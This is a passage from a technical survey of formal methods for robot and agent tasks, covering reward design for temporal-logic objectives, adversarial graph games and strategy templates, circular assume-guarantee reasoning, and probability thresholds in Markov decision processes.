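*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out flaws in an earlier claim that suitable rewards, penalties and a discount factor close to 1 avoid such failures whenever some policy can satisfy the task almost surely. Rewards can fail for persistence too. A robot that leaves region a for one step in every 100 collects 99% of the possible reward for being there but never satisfies FG a.

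One remedy, from *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), is to discount only when the robot earns a reward. The first visit earns 1, the second ζ, the third ζ² and so on, however long the robot takes between them. Infinitely many visits earn 1/(1 − ζ) in total. With ζ = 0.99, the loop is now worth 100 and the door 50. But a policy that makes 300 visits and then stops earns 95, more than the 90 for a policy that visits forever with probability 0.9. How close ζ must be to 1 therefore depends on the environment, and a learner isn't given that threshold in advance.

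Other methods use two discount factors, one for goal states and one for the rest. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, 2024) shows that the equation for the states' values can have several solutions when the second factor is 1. In a loop with no goal states, the equation requires only that all the states have the same value, so any number satisfies it. Requiring the value to be zero in every such loop that the robot can't leave makes the solution unique.

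### Learning tasks that never end

According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), many learning methods handle only finite versions of temporal logic because infinite-horizon properties are hard to learn. Reward machines have the same limit. Systems that accept the full logic generally use Büchi automata and give the policy the automaton's current state as an extra input. For GF a ∧ GF b, that state can be the same bit used in turn-taking to record whether a or b is next.

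Persistence is harder to track, because no finite run can show that the robot has left *a* for the last time. Jackermeier and colleagues use *limit-deterministic* Büchi automata, which let the agent decide when persistence begins. One of their examples is F red ∨ FG green, "reach red at some time, or eventually stay in green forever". The agent can go to red or take an extra action called a jump, which changes the automaton's state without moving the robot. The jump commits the agent to staying in green from then on. Jumping too early can make the agent fail the task, but waiting a little longer in green does no harm. *PlatoLTL* (2026) uses the same kind of automaton to train one agent on many formulas.

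Sharpless and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns the coupled values with a neural network, and compared it with one that adds the automaton's state to the input. Theirs had the highest success rate in all three of their complex simulated environments. They also ran it on two small drones and a four-legged robot. Each drone had to keep visiting delivery targets and returning to the four-legged robot for supplies, while avoiding buildings, the other drone and a no-fly zone. The four-legged robot learned to move between the drones and meet each one near its target, and the robots made their deliveries without a crash. The simulated runs were limited in length, so their success rates are good evidence that the robots keep returning for a while, but can't establish that the visits continue forever.

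## Combining winning strategies against an adversarial environment

A robot that shares a building with people, lifts and other machines may need a guarantee that holds whatever they do. Computer scientists model this as a game on a graph. Each position belongs either to the *system* (the robot and its controller) or to the *environment* (everything else). The owner of the current position picks the next move, and the moves produce an infinite run. A *winning strategy* for the system is a policy that makes every run satisfy the required property, however the environment moves. The *winning region* is the set of positions from which the system has such a strategy.

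For the goal "eventually reach the target", an algorithm finds the winning region by working backwards. It starts with the set of target positions and keeps adding system positions with at least one move into the set and environment positions whose every move leads into the set. The result is the *attractor* of the target. From any position outside the attractor, the environment has a strategy that keeps the run from ever reaching the target.

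In all the games below, one side or the other has a winning strategy from each position, so any result about "and" for one side gives a result about "or" for the other. For example, if the system cannot force the run to visit both a and b, the environment can ensure that the run either never visits a or never visits b.

### When the environment chooses the branch

Suppose a robot enters a lift, the environment decides whether the lift stops at floor a or floor b, and the robot then stays on that floor forever. The robot can guarantee "eventually a or eventually b", but it cannot guarantee "eventually a" or "eventually b" alone. The same is true of "never a or never b", and of a disjunction of two recurrence goals or two persistence goals.

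A strategy that wins one part of a disjunction wins the whole, so the winning region of the disjunction includes the winning regions of both parts. As in the lift example, it can also include positions in neither region. To find them, an engineer has to solve the disjunction as a single task, for instance by computing the attractor of a and b together instead of taking the union of their separate attractors.

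*Generalised Reachability Games* (Bose, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five targets. The system can go to one particular target and visit no others, or it can go to a position where the environment picks the next move and every choice leads to two of the other four. The system can therefore guarantee visiting two targets, but the only specific target it can guarantee is the first.

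This gap arises only from the environment's choices. If the system owned every position, it could pick the whole run, and a run that satisfies "a or b" satisfies a or satisfies b. For conjunctions, the gap arises only from the system's choices. If the environment owns every position, the winning region of the conjunction is exactly the intersection of the separate winning regions, because the system has no decisions to make and its two guarantees therefore cannot require different ones. *The surprising complexity of generalized reachability games* (Fijalkow and Horn, 2010) notes this equality for reachability goals.

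### Visiting every target

When the system has choices, the winning region of a conjunction can be smaller than the intersection of the individual goals' winning regions. The one-way fork is in the winning regions of both "eventually x" and "eventually y", but not in the winning region of their conjunction.

Bose and colleagues give a simple test for the case where each target is a single position. The system can visit all the targets exactly when its starting position lies in every target's attractor and, of any two attractors, one contains the other. It then visits the target with the smallest attractor first, because that target lies inside all the other attractors. At the fork, the attractor of x contains the fork and x, and the attractor of y contains the fork and y. Neither attractor contains the other, so the system cannot visit both targets.

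A strategy for visiting several targets may need memory even if reaching each target alone does not. For example, suppose the system can go left to one target and return, or go right to a second target from which it cannot return. To visit both, it has to go left the first time and right the second time from the same position.

Far more memory may be needed when a target is a set of positions. Fijalkow and Horn use a game that one can picture as a robot taking calls from a dispatcher. The robot must visit all k rooms. Each call names one room, and the robot can either visit that room and come back for another call, or visit all the other rooms and end its shift. It wins by visiting each room the first time the dispatcher names it, and visiting all the others as soon as the dispatcher repeats a room.

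To do this, the robot has to remember which rooms the dispatcher has named. With k rooms there are 2ᵏ possible sets, but the robot has already won once the set is complete, so it only has to distinguish 2ᵏ − 1 of them, or 1,023 for ten rooms. Fijalkow and Horn prove that no strategy with fewer memory states wins this game, and that 2ᵏ − 1 states are enough for any game with k targets.

### Why several goals are hard and several patrols are easy

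Deciding whether the system can reach one target takes time proportional to the size of the game. Fijalkow and Horn prove that deciding whether it can reach all of several targets is PSPACE-complete. They do this by translating logical formulas into games. For example, in the game for the formula "for every x there is a y such that for every z, (x or not y) and (not y or z)", the environment picks x, the system picks y, and then the environment picks z. Each choice is true or false, and takes the run through a position that stands for that value.

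In the formula (x or not y) and (not y or z), each bracket becomes a target containing the positions that would make it true. The targets are therefore {x, not y} and {not y, z}, and the system wins by choosing "not y", which lies in both. In general, the system can reach all the targets exactly when the formula is true, and deciding whether such formulas are true is the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

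The number of goals makes the problem hard. An algorithm can add the set of targets already visited to each position and then solve an ordinary reachability game, but with k goals this makes the game 2ᵏ times larger, a factor of 8 for three goals and about a million for twenty. Bose and colleagues show that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even when every target has three positions. Solving it takes polynomial time when every target is a single position, and the case of two positions per target is still open.

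When the system must visit every one of k rooms, the environment's goal is a disjunction of safety properties: "never in room 1, or never in room 2, and so on up to room k". Deciding whether the system can achieve such a disjunction when the roles are swapped is therefore also PSPACE-complete. Its strategy may need as many memory states as there are ways to choose half of the k rooms (rounding down), which is 252 for ten rooms. A conjunction of safety properties needs no memory, because it is a single safety property with more hazards.

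Recurrence goals are much easier to combine than reaching goals. A robot that visits rooms in rotation needs to remember only which room comes next, not which ones it has already visited, so one memory state per goal is enough. *Generalized Parity Games* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman, 2007) lists conjunctions of recurrence goals among the cases solvable in polynomial time.

### Parity conditions

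A *parity condition* assigns each position a whole number, its priority. A run satisfies the condition if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. This covers several familiar tasks:

- For "at the charger again and again", the charger has priority 2 and every other position has priority 1.
- For "from some moment on, always at the goal", the goal has priority 0 and every other position has priority 1.
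- For "if at the goal infinitely often, then also at the charger infinitely often", the charger has priority 2, the goal 1 and every other position 0.

Any formula of linear temporal logic becomes a parity condition once the positions include enough memory, so researchers often treat parity games as the general case. A winning strategy for a single parity condition needs no further memory. As of October 2026, *Lasso Games* (2026) places deciding who wins in both NP and coNP, which means that winning and losing both have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) mentions algorithms for this problem that are only slightly slower than polynomial.

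Deciding whether the system can win is harder with two parity conditions than with one. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the problem is coNP-complete for a conjunction of parity conditions and NP-complete for a disjunction, even when there are only two. Neither version has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

Their proof for "or" uses a logic puzzle. Given a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂", the puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. In each round of the game, the environment names a clause and the system answers with one part of it, such as "not x₂". The rounds continue forever. Under the first parity condition, the answer "xₖ" has priority 2k and "not xₖ" has priority 2k + 1. Under the second condition, the two priorities are swapped.

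If an assignment solves the puzzle, the system can always answer in line with it. The highest-numbered variable that keeps coming up then always gets the same answer. That answer's priority is even under one of the two conditions, so the system wins the disjunction. If no assignment works, any memoryless strategy gives contradictory answers to two of the clauses, such as "x₃" to one and "not x₃" to the other. The environment can alternate between those clauses, which makes the highest priority 7 under both conditions, so the system loses. Memory would not help the system, because a disjunction of parity conditions never requires it.

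An engineer can always merge two parity conditions into one, since the general class is closed under "and". But according to *Algorithm and Strategy Construction for Sure-Almost-Sure Stochastic Parity Games* (2026), an exponential increase in size is unavoidable, so the merged condition may be too large to use.

The table lists the results for k properties of the same class. The linear-time entries and the exponential memory for parity come from *Window Parity Games* (2016).

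| Properties | Deciding "and" | Memory for "and" | Deciding "or" | Memory for "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | linear time | none | PSPACE-complete | exponential in k |
| Reaching | PSPACE-complete | 2ᵏ − 1 states | linear time | none |
| Recurrence | polynomial time | k states | polynomial time | none |
| Persistence | polynomial time | none | polynomial time | none |
| Parity | coNP-complete | can be exponential | NP-complete | none |

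These are worst cases. Chatterjee and colleagues note that parity games with several conditions can also be solved in polynomial time if the number of conditions and the number of priorities are both fixed.

### Joining strategy templates

Anand and colleagues use strategy templates, which avoid merging the conditions. They call the three kinds of mark described earlier *unsafe*, for forbidden moves; *co-live*, for moves the system may take only finitely often; and *live group*, for moves it must keep choosing from.

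The conflict test for joined templates applies to each system position. At least one move from the position must be neither unsafe nor co-live. If a live group has moves from that position, at least one of those moves must also be neither unsafe nor co-live.

If every position passes, the system can win by deleting all unsafe and co-live moves and rotating through the remaining moves at each position. For safety alone, this amounts to following the permitted-action sets.

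Anand and colleagues illustrate the method with a game that has six positions, a to f. The system can stay at a or move from there to b, c or d. From d it can move to a, b or e. At b, the environment chooses between a and d. A run that enters e is certain to pass through b, and the system can no longer be sure of avoiding f. There are three requirements:

| Requirement | Template |
|---|---|
| Never f | d→e is unsafe |
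| c or d again and again | a→c and a→d form a live group |
| From some moment on, never b | a→b, d→b and d→e are co-live |

At a, the system can still stay or move to c or d, and both moves of the live group are available. At d, it can still return to a. There is no conflict, so rotating through these moves satisfies all three requirements. If the move from a to d later becomes unavailable, perhaps because a motor fails, the move from a to c still satisfies the live group, without any new computation.

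### Solutions that templates miss

The method also fails for a pair of requirements in the same game. Suppose the system must eventually stop visiting b and also satisfy a parity condition that accepts either "b again and again" or "from some moment on, always a". Staying at a satisfies both requirements, and the system can reach a from every position.

But the template for the parity condition commits to the first option. It puts a→b, d→b and d→e into a live group, and the other template marks the same three moves as co-live. The test finds conflicts at a and d. The method then requires the system to eventually stop visiting both positions. This is impossible here, so the method reports that the system cannot win from any position.

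Templates for plain recurrence can miss solutions too. They exclude policies that first give the environment a chance to help, as in the earlier example where d had to recur, and they can exclude a longer route that the system fully controls. Suppose a hospital robot can leave home through a ward or a corridor. The ward leads only to the charger. From the corridor, the robot can continue to the charger or turn back home, and from the charger it returns home. The robot must keep visiting the charger and must eventually stop entering the ward. Always taking the corridor to the charger satisfies both tasks.

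Under the published rules, however, the recurrence template puts the move from home to the ward in a live group, because the ward always leads to the charger. It leaves out the move from home to the corridor, because the robot could still turn back from there. The persistence template marks the move into the ward as co-live. The test therefore finds a conflict at home and requires the robot to eventually stop visiting home. Every loop on this map passes through home, so the method finds no solution.

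The method misses some solutions in exchange for speed. For parity conditions with three priorities, its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and grows linearly with the number of conditions. *Solving Streett and Emerson-Lei Games with Universal Trees* (2026) gives a faster exact algorithm for conjunctions of such conditions, but the problem is still coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can find every solution unless P = NP.

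The benchmark games on which the method missed nothing came from a synthesis competition. Anand and colleagues added randomly generated parity conditions to most of these games, and such conditions may conflict in different ways from the requirements engineers write for one robot. A few runs exceeded the ten-second limit.

The speed advantage depends on when the conditions arrive. On the games with random conditions, when all conditions were available at once, Anand and colleagues' program averaged 60 milliseconds and the complete algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues averaged 47. The program was still faster in 93% of games, but a few slow cases raised its average. When the conditions arrived one at a time, the program took 91 milliseconds and the complete algorithm took 208. The program could keep its existing templates and add a new one, while the complete algorithm had to start again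 each time.

### Templates with chance and with budgets

Phalakarn and colleagues' templates for systems that involve chance also allow for an opponent, so the system has to win with probability one against every environment strategy. The templates cover safety, reaching, recurrence, persistence and parity. For parity, the researchers replace each chance position with a small group of positions that the system and the environment control, and solve the result as an ordinary game. If the system wins the new game, it wins the original with probability one.

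Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, developed templates for games with budgets. In an *energy game*, each move adds to or subtracts from a store of energy, which must never fall below zero. The template gives each move an activation level, the least energy at which the system can take that move and still keep the store from ever falling below zero. For example, if a direct route to a charging station uses 4 units and a detour uses 7, a robot with 5 units may take only the direct route, while a robot with 8 may take either.

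Unlike the templates for recurrence, energy templates capture every winning strategy. "Never run out of energy" is a safety property once the position includes the remaining charge, so the activation levels compactly represent its permitted-action sets. For *mean-payoff* games, where the long-run average of gains and losses must be at least zero, the templates capture every finite-memory winning strategy. Anand and colleagues also combine energy templates with a bounded version of the earlier templates, so that a robot can add a new patrol goal to an existing energy limit without solving the whole game again.

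## Components that rely on each other: circular assume-guarantee reasoning

A winning strategy has to work whatever the environment does. This requirement can be too strong when the environment is another robot with a guarantee of its own. Suppose two robots carry a table, one at each end. Neither can keep the table level if its partner may do anything, but each can do its part as long as the other does.

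An *assume-guarantee specification* describes this kind of conditional promise. It is usually written ⟨E⟩ C ⟨M⟩, which means that component C must satisfy the guarantee M provided that its environment satisfies the assumption E. Abadi and Lamport (1993) point out in *Composing Specifications* that an assumption does not constrain the environment. For example, a keyboard driver may assume that nobody presses two keys at once, but it cannot stop anyone from doing so.

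When two components each assume what the other guarantees, it is tempting to cancel the assumptions. If A keeps P provided that B keeps Q, and B keeps Q provided that A keeps P, then A and B running side by side should keep both:

from ⟨Q⟩ A ⟨P⟩ and ⟨P⟩ B ⟨Q⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ A ∥ B ⟨P ∧ Q⟩.

Here A ∥ B is the combined system, and "true" means that nothing is assumed. This *circular rule* would save a lot of work, because an engineer could check each component alone. Two components with 1,000 states each can have a million states when combined, and every further component multiplies that number.

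### One pair of robots, two promises

Suppose each robot starts with its end of the table at a height of 1 metre. At every later step, each robot moves its end to the height the other end had one step earlier.

Suppose each robot guarantees that its end is always at 1 metre. Each robot meets its guarantee if the other does, and the pair meets both, so the circular rule gives the right answer here.

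Now suppose the table has to go over a low wall, and the promise is "my end is eventually at 1.2 metres". The robots behave exactly as before, each copying the other's height one step later, so each still keeps its promise if the other does. But when they work together, both ends stay at 1 metre forever, so the rule gives the wrong answer.

*Open Systems in TLA* (Abadi and Lamport, 1994) makes the same point with two programs that copy each other's variables, and *Composing Specifications* makes it with messages. In the message version, one process sends a "1" only after it receives a "2", and the other sends a "2" only after it receives a "1". Neither process ever sends its message if the other never does, and together they send nothing. Each process also guarantees that it will eventually send its message if the other eventually does. Both processes meet this second guarantee even though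 no message is ever sent, because the condition is never met for either one.

### Induction on time

For safety, the circular rule is sound if each promise lasts one step longer than the assumption behind it. Suppose that A and B both meet these two requirements:

- The component keeps its promise at step 0, whatever the other does.
- If the other component has kept its promise through step n, this component keeps its own through step n + 1.

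Both promises hold at step 0. If both hold through step n, then each component's assumption has held through step n, so both promises hold through step n + 1. By induction, both promises hold at every step. Any violation of a safety property occurs at a specific step, so the whole run satisfies both.

The table robots meet both requirements for "always at 1 metre" because each starts at 1 metre, and its height at step n + 1 is the other's height at step n.

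The components still depend on each other in a circle, but each time around the circle leads to an earlier time step, so the chain of dependence must end at step 0. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives a real example from the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant computer networks. The computers need synchronised clocks to agree on which of them are working, and need that agreement to synchronise their clocks. But synchronisation in round t depends only on the agreement in round t − 1, which depends on synchronisation in round t − 2, and so on.

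The two requirements are empty for "eventually at 1.2 metres", because no finite beginning of a run can break that promise. Both robots therefore trivially keep it through every step n. The induction succeeds, but it proves only that the robots can still lift the table later, not that they will. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission", because they happen at no particular moment. The argument still needs a first step that one robot takes without waiting for the other.

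A deadline would expose the problem because it turns the promise into a safety property. If each end must reach 1.2 metres by step 10, neither robot has broken its promise at step 9, so under the second requirement each robot must have lifted its end by step 10, regardless of the other. The copying robots fail this check, which shows the engineer that one of them has to go first.

### Why a plain "if" is too weak

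The simplest way to formalise a conditional promise is as an implication between properties of the whole run, such as "if Q holds, then P holds". Together, Q → P and P → Q don't imply P ∧ Q, even when P and Q are both safety properties. A run in which both ends of the table drop satisfies both implications because P and Q are both false.

To see how the possible forms differ, suppose B first breaks its promise at step 5:

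| Form of A's specification | How long A must keep its promise |
|---|---|
| If B keeps its promise forever, so does A | no minimum |
| A keeps its promise at least as long as B does | through step 4 |
| A keeps its promise one step longer than B does | through step 5 |

Only the last form supports the induction. With "at least as long", both components may break their guarantees at the same step, because each guarantee has still held for as long as the other.

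A real component can rarely exploit the weaker forms. A could break its promise first under a plain implication only if it could predict that B would break its own later. It could break its promise at the same step as B only if it could react to B without delay. *Open Systems in TLA* therefore treats the three forms as allowing the same implementations, and adopts the last because it leads to simpler rules.

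This reasoning requires each component to be responsible for its own guarantee. Suppose both robots guarantee that the table never falls, each assuming that the table never falls. Every robot satisfies this, including one that lets go at once, because the assumption and the guarantee are the same statement. Abadi and Lamport exclude such cases by requiring that only the component can break its guarantee and only its environment can break its assumption. For a safety property, one can check whether the component or its environment took the step that broke it.

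### Guarantees that include progress

Misra and Chandy gave the first rule of this kind in *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), for programs that communicate only by messages. They specified each process by a pair of assertions, one about what it receives and one about what it does. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) proves safety by induction on the number of messages sent, while liveness needs a separate argument, similar to a proof that a program terminates.

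*Composing Specifications* also allows liveness in the guarantees, provided that every *assumption* is a safety property. For example, two delivery robots might share a corridor. Each is guaranteed never to block the corridor and to return to its charger again and again, assuming the other never blocks the corridor. The induction on time shows that neither robot ever blocks it. Both assumptions therefore hold unconditionally, so both robots keep returning to their chargers. Neither robot's progress depends on the other's, so the liveness guarantees are not circular.

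In the general theorem, each assumption must follow from the safety parts of all the guarantees, together with whatever the engineer assumes about the world outside the combined system. The table robots do not meet this condition, because every run satisfies the safety part of "eventually at 1.2 metres", so it implies nothing about lifting.

An engineer can always remove a liveness assumption by moving it into the guarantee, so that robot A assumes nothing and guarantees "if B eventually lifts, A eventually lifts". The theorem then applies, but it yields only the two conditional statements, which the motionless robots satisfy.

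In *Assumption/Guarantee Specifications in Linear-Time Temporal Logic*, Jonsson and Tsay derive similar rules using ordinary temporal logic with operators for the past. They apply them to two queues in series, which exchange numbers through a channel. The sender must not overwrite a number before the receiver has acknowledged it, and the receiver must not acknowledge a number before it arrives, so each queue relies on the other to follow the protocol. If the queues can hold 3 and 4 numbers, the rules show that together they behave like a queue that can hold 8, because the channel holds one more.

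### McMillan's rule for liveness

Two components can each depend on the other to make progress. Suppose robots A and B receive jobs in a workshop, and a job may need a part that the other robot makes in one of its own jobs. A waits for B on some days, and B waits for A on others. Each robot can guarantee that it eventually finishes every job it receives only if the other robot's guarantee holds.

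*Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) restores the induction by applying it to the time a job arrives. To prove that a job arriving at step t is eventually finished, the engineer may assume that every job arriving before t is eventually finished. If jobs only need parts from jobs that arrived earlier, every chain of waiting jobs leads back to one that needs no parts from other jobs. The induction doesn't use finishing times, so the proof needs no bound on how long a job takes.

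In general, the rule proves that each promise in a set holds at every step. The proof for step t may assume all the promises at earlier steps. It may also assume some promises at step t, as long as these same-step assumptions follow a fixed order without circles. For instance, A's jobs may use parts from B's jobs that arrived at the same step if B's jobs never use parts from A's same-step jobs.

The rule is sound because no promise can be the first to fail. If any promise failed, there would be an earliest step at which one did and, among the promises failing at that step, one that comes first in the order. Everything that promise's proof assumes would be true, so the promise would hold at that step, which is a contradiction. The argument works even though an observer at step t could not tell that a job arriving then will never be finished, because in any given run the job either is eventually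 finished or is not.

The rule correctly rejects the copying robots. At step 0 there are no earlier promises to assume, so we would have to prove that robot A eventually lifts no matter what robot B does, which is false.

McMillan applied the rule to Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions out of order. An instruction can't finish until it receives its inputs, which are the results of other instructions, so the execution units can be waiting for one another. But an instruction that produces a result always enters the processor at least one step before an instruction that uses it. McMillan reduced the proof that every instruction finishes to five model-checking problems with at most 20 state variables each. Checking all five took 3.2 seconds on a computer of the time. The proof covers processors with any number of registers and execution units.

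Rushby later checked a two-component version of the rule with PVS, a program that verifies proofs. The proof is a short induction on time, although other groups had apparently tried for months to do something similar and failed.

### Correct systems that the rules cannot prove

A sound rule never proves anything false, but it may fail to prove something true. *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* (Namjoshi and Trefler, 2010) gives simple examples of such failures for both McMillan's rule and a later rule by Abadi and Lamport.

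The example for McMillan's rule has two jugglers, A and B, with four balls, one in each hand. At every step, the ball in each left hand moves to the same juggler's right hand, and the ball in each right hand moves to the other juggler's left hand, so all four hands are always full. Suppose an engineer wants to prove only two promises, that A's left hand is always full and that B's left hand is always full. A's left hand is full at the next step if B's right hand is full now, but neither promise mentions B's right hand. No choice of assumptions from the two promises is therefore enough to complete the proof.

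In the example for Abadi and Lamport's rule, only one process depends on the other, so there is no circle. The first process keeps setting a variable y to true, and the second keeps copying y into x, so x is true again and again. The rule cannot prove this, because the proof needs the liveness of the first process. The rule allows only assumptions that follow from safety guarantees, and here those guarantees allow every behavior.

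The new rule that Namjoshi and Trefler propose lets the engineer add a *helper* property for each component. Let the promises be p for A and q for B, and the helpers h for A and k for B. The engineer checks A alone and has to show that, if k and q have held at every earlier step, then

- h holds now, and
- if k also holds now, p holds now.

The check for B swaps the roles. Each step of the induction therefore establishes both helpers first and then both promises. For the jugglers, each helper is "my right hand is full", and both checks succeed.

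This rule is sound, and it is also complete, meaning that suitable helpers exist whenever the combined system satisfies both guarantees. If any outside assumption concerns only the variables that the two components share, the helpers can be limited to those variables too. The proof of completeness builds each helper from a full description of what the component can do to the shared variables, so the helper may be nearly as complicated as the component, and a proof that uses it may be hard to find.

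Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to convert any proof that uses their circular rule into a non-circular proof, and back again. For the table, the non-circular proof has two parts. Robot A guarantees, with no assumption, that its end stays at 1 metre one step longer than B's does. Given A's guarantee, B guarantees that both ends stay at 1 metre forever. The circular form is therefore a convenience that lets engineers describe each component the way they usually think about it.

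### Maier's impossibility theorem

Maier's *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (2003) seems to contradict this result. His theorem concerns rules that add a *side condition* to the plain circular premises to block the unsound cases. Such a rule is *compositional* if we can evaluate its side condition by running a fixed number of checks on each component separately and then combining the results. The rule is *complete*, in Maier's sense, if the side condition holds whenever the premises and the conclusion are both true.

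An example shows why no such rule can work. Suppose a door opens only when two controllers both permit it. Each controller permits it at just one step, and each controller's promise is "the door never opens". The promise holds if the steps differ, say 3 and 7, but the door may open if both steps are 3. The circular premises are true in both cases, because each is only the statement that the door never opens if the door never opens.

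Suppose the side condition depends on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the second controller. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, so among 1,025 controllers with different steps, at least two give the same answers. Suppose these are the controllers for steps 3 and 7, and the first controller permits opening at step 3. The side condition must then either accept both pairs (3, 3) and (3, 7), which makes the rule unsound, or reject both, which makes it incomplete. Adding more questions makes the smallest counterexample larger but doesn't eliminate it.

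Namjoshi and Trefler's rule avoids this limitation because it uses helpers. For the pair (3, 7), the engineer can choose "the door is closed except perhaps at step 3" for the first controller and the same statement with step 7 for the second. The second helper implies that the door is closed at step 3, and the first implies that it is closed at step 7. A helper can refer to any step, so it can carry more information than any fixed list of questions.

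The two results therefore define completeness differently. Maier calls a rule complete if it can be used to recognise every correct case from given premises, while Namjoshi and Trefler require only that some choice of auxiliary properties makes the premises provable. Discussing an earlier version of Namjoshi and Trefler's paper, Maier concludes that any sound, compositional circular rule that is complete in their sense must use such properties. The engineer has to search for these properties instead of analysing the combined system.

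### Learned components

In 2026, researchers began to apply circular reasoning to teams of learning agents. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. Only the pair (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most reward from (1, 0). A shield that protects each agent against everything the other might do has to forbid both from choosing 1, which leaves only (0, 0) of the three safe pairs.

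Their remedy is a *contract*, which gives every agent a local obligation. If agent 2 must always choose 0, agent 1 may choose either number, and the team can play (1, 0). To use (0, 1), the team needs a different contract. A learning algorithm searches for the most rewarding contract among those a program has certified in advance, so the team stays safe during the search.

The earlier method in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* orders the agents and lets each rely only on earlier ones. That would be enough for this small example, since agent 2 can choose 0 without any help. Adalat and colleagues also allow obligations that depend on one another in a circle. They certify the whole contract at once by computing sets of permitted actions for which every combination of the agents' choices preserves every obligation. The argument is again induction on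 time, which works because they restrict the obligations to safety formulas. The guarantee also needs a finite model that captures everything relevant to safety.

For tasks that have to finish, Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, combine contracts with timeouts and required success probabilities. In their test environment, a knight, a rook and a king, which move as in chess, must press coloured plates to open gates so the king can reach a throne. An automaton for the whole task records which events must happen and in what order. For each event, a contract makes one agent responsible for causing it, while others may only need to observe it. The king, for example, waits for the last gate to open and then goes to the throne.

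This arrangement supplies the first step that the silent processes lacked, because some agent is responsible for the next event, and the timeout limits how long the others wait. It assumes that agents not taking part can idle without getting in the way. In three benchmarks, with five training runs each, the trained teams completed every evaluation episode.

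## "Succeed with probability at least 0.95": probability thresholds

When chance affects the outcome of each move, the same policy can succeed on one run and fail on the next. "Reach the goal with probability at least 0.95" is therefore a requirement on all of a policy's runs, weighted by how likely they are, and no single run satisfies or violates it. A successful run could easily come from a policy that succeeds 99% of the time or from one that succeeds only half the time.

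If 95% of a policy's runs satisfy one property and 95% satisfy another, the share that satisfies both depends on how much the failures overlap.

### One policy, many requirements

Suppose a robot's policy stays off the stairs with probability 0.95 and delivers on time with probability 0.95. Out of 100 equally likely runs, five end on the stairs and five are late. If these are the same five runs, 95 runs satisfy both requirements. If they are ten different runs, only 90 do. In general, if one policy satisfies a with probability p and b with probability q, then

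max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(a and b) ≤ min(p, q).

These are the *Fréchet bounds*. The lower bound holds because the probability of failing at least one requirement is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities, (1 − p) + (1 − q). The upper bound holds because a run that satisfies both requirements satisfies each one. For "a or b", the probability lies between max(p, q) and min(1, p + q). If the failures were independent, the robot would meet both requirements with probability 0.9025, but a wet floor may well cause both kinds of failure.

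Failure probabilities add up across requirements, so with twenty requirements at 0.95 each, the probability that at least one fails can reach 20 × 0.05 = 1, and the lower bound on the probability of satisfying all twenty is zero. This worst case occurs if each run has exactly one of twenty equally likely faults and each fault breaks a different requirement. Every requirement then holds with probability 0.95, but no run satisfies all twenty.

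An engineer can use the same sum in reverse to divide an allowed failure probability among the requirements. To meet all twenty with probability at least 0.95, the policy may fail each one with probability up to 0.0025, which raises each threshold to 0.9975. The shares can also be unequal. For example, allowing 0.03 for one difficult requirement leaves 0.02 for the other nineteen, or about 0.001 each.

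If each requirement holds with probability one, they all hold together with probability one, because their failure probabilities are all zero and add up to zero. This is true even for an infinite numbered list of requirements. For example, a policy that visits each of the rooms 1, 2, 3 and so on with probability one also visits all of them with probability one. The argument fails only for collections too large to number. If a robot tosses a fair coin forever, the tosses differ from any particular infinite sequence of heads and tails with probability one, but they can't differ from every sequence, because they always produce one.

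### Two policies and a trade-off

The Fréchet lower bound applies only when a single policy meets both thresholds. At the one-way fork, one policy always reaches x and another always reaches y, but a policy that chooses between them by coin toss reaches each with probability 0.5 and never reaches both.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three actions and two targets. A policy can also choose between the actions at random, as in the last row of the table.

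| Choice | Probability of reaching target 1 | Probability of reaching target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Action 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Action 2 with probability 0.4, action 3 with probability 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.62 |

One policy can meet a threshold of 0.6 for target 1, and another can meet a threshold of 0.8 for target 2, but no policy can meet both. The *Pareto curve* is the set of achievable probability pairs in which neither probability can be raised without lowering the other. Here it consists of two line segments, one from the point for action 2 to the point for action 3, and the other from there to the point for action 1.

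Action 3 meets the requirement "target 1 with probability at least 0.5, and target 2 with probability at least 0.5". It does not meet the requirement "both targets with probability at least 0.5", because no run reaches both. An engineer who needs one robot to do both jobs on the same trip has to set the threshold on the probability of reaching both targets in the same run.

Etessami and colleagues find a policy that meets several separate thresholds by solving for its flows. The flow for a state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state. In every state except the targets, the flow out must equal the flow in plus the probability of starting there. The flow into a target is the probability of reaching it. These conditions are linear, so a standard optimisation method either finds flows that meet every threshold or proves that none exist. In each state,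 the policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to its flow.

The method handles any properties that linear temporal logic can express by translating them into reaching tasks, and its running time is polynomial in the size of the Markov decision process. Computing the whole Pareto curve exactly can take longer, because the number of corners may grow faster than any polynomial. Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate the curve to any chosen accuracy.

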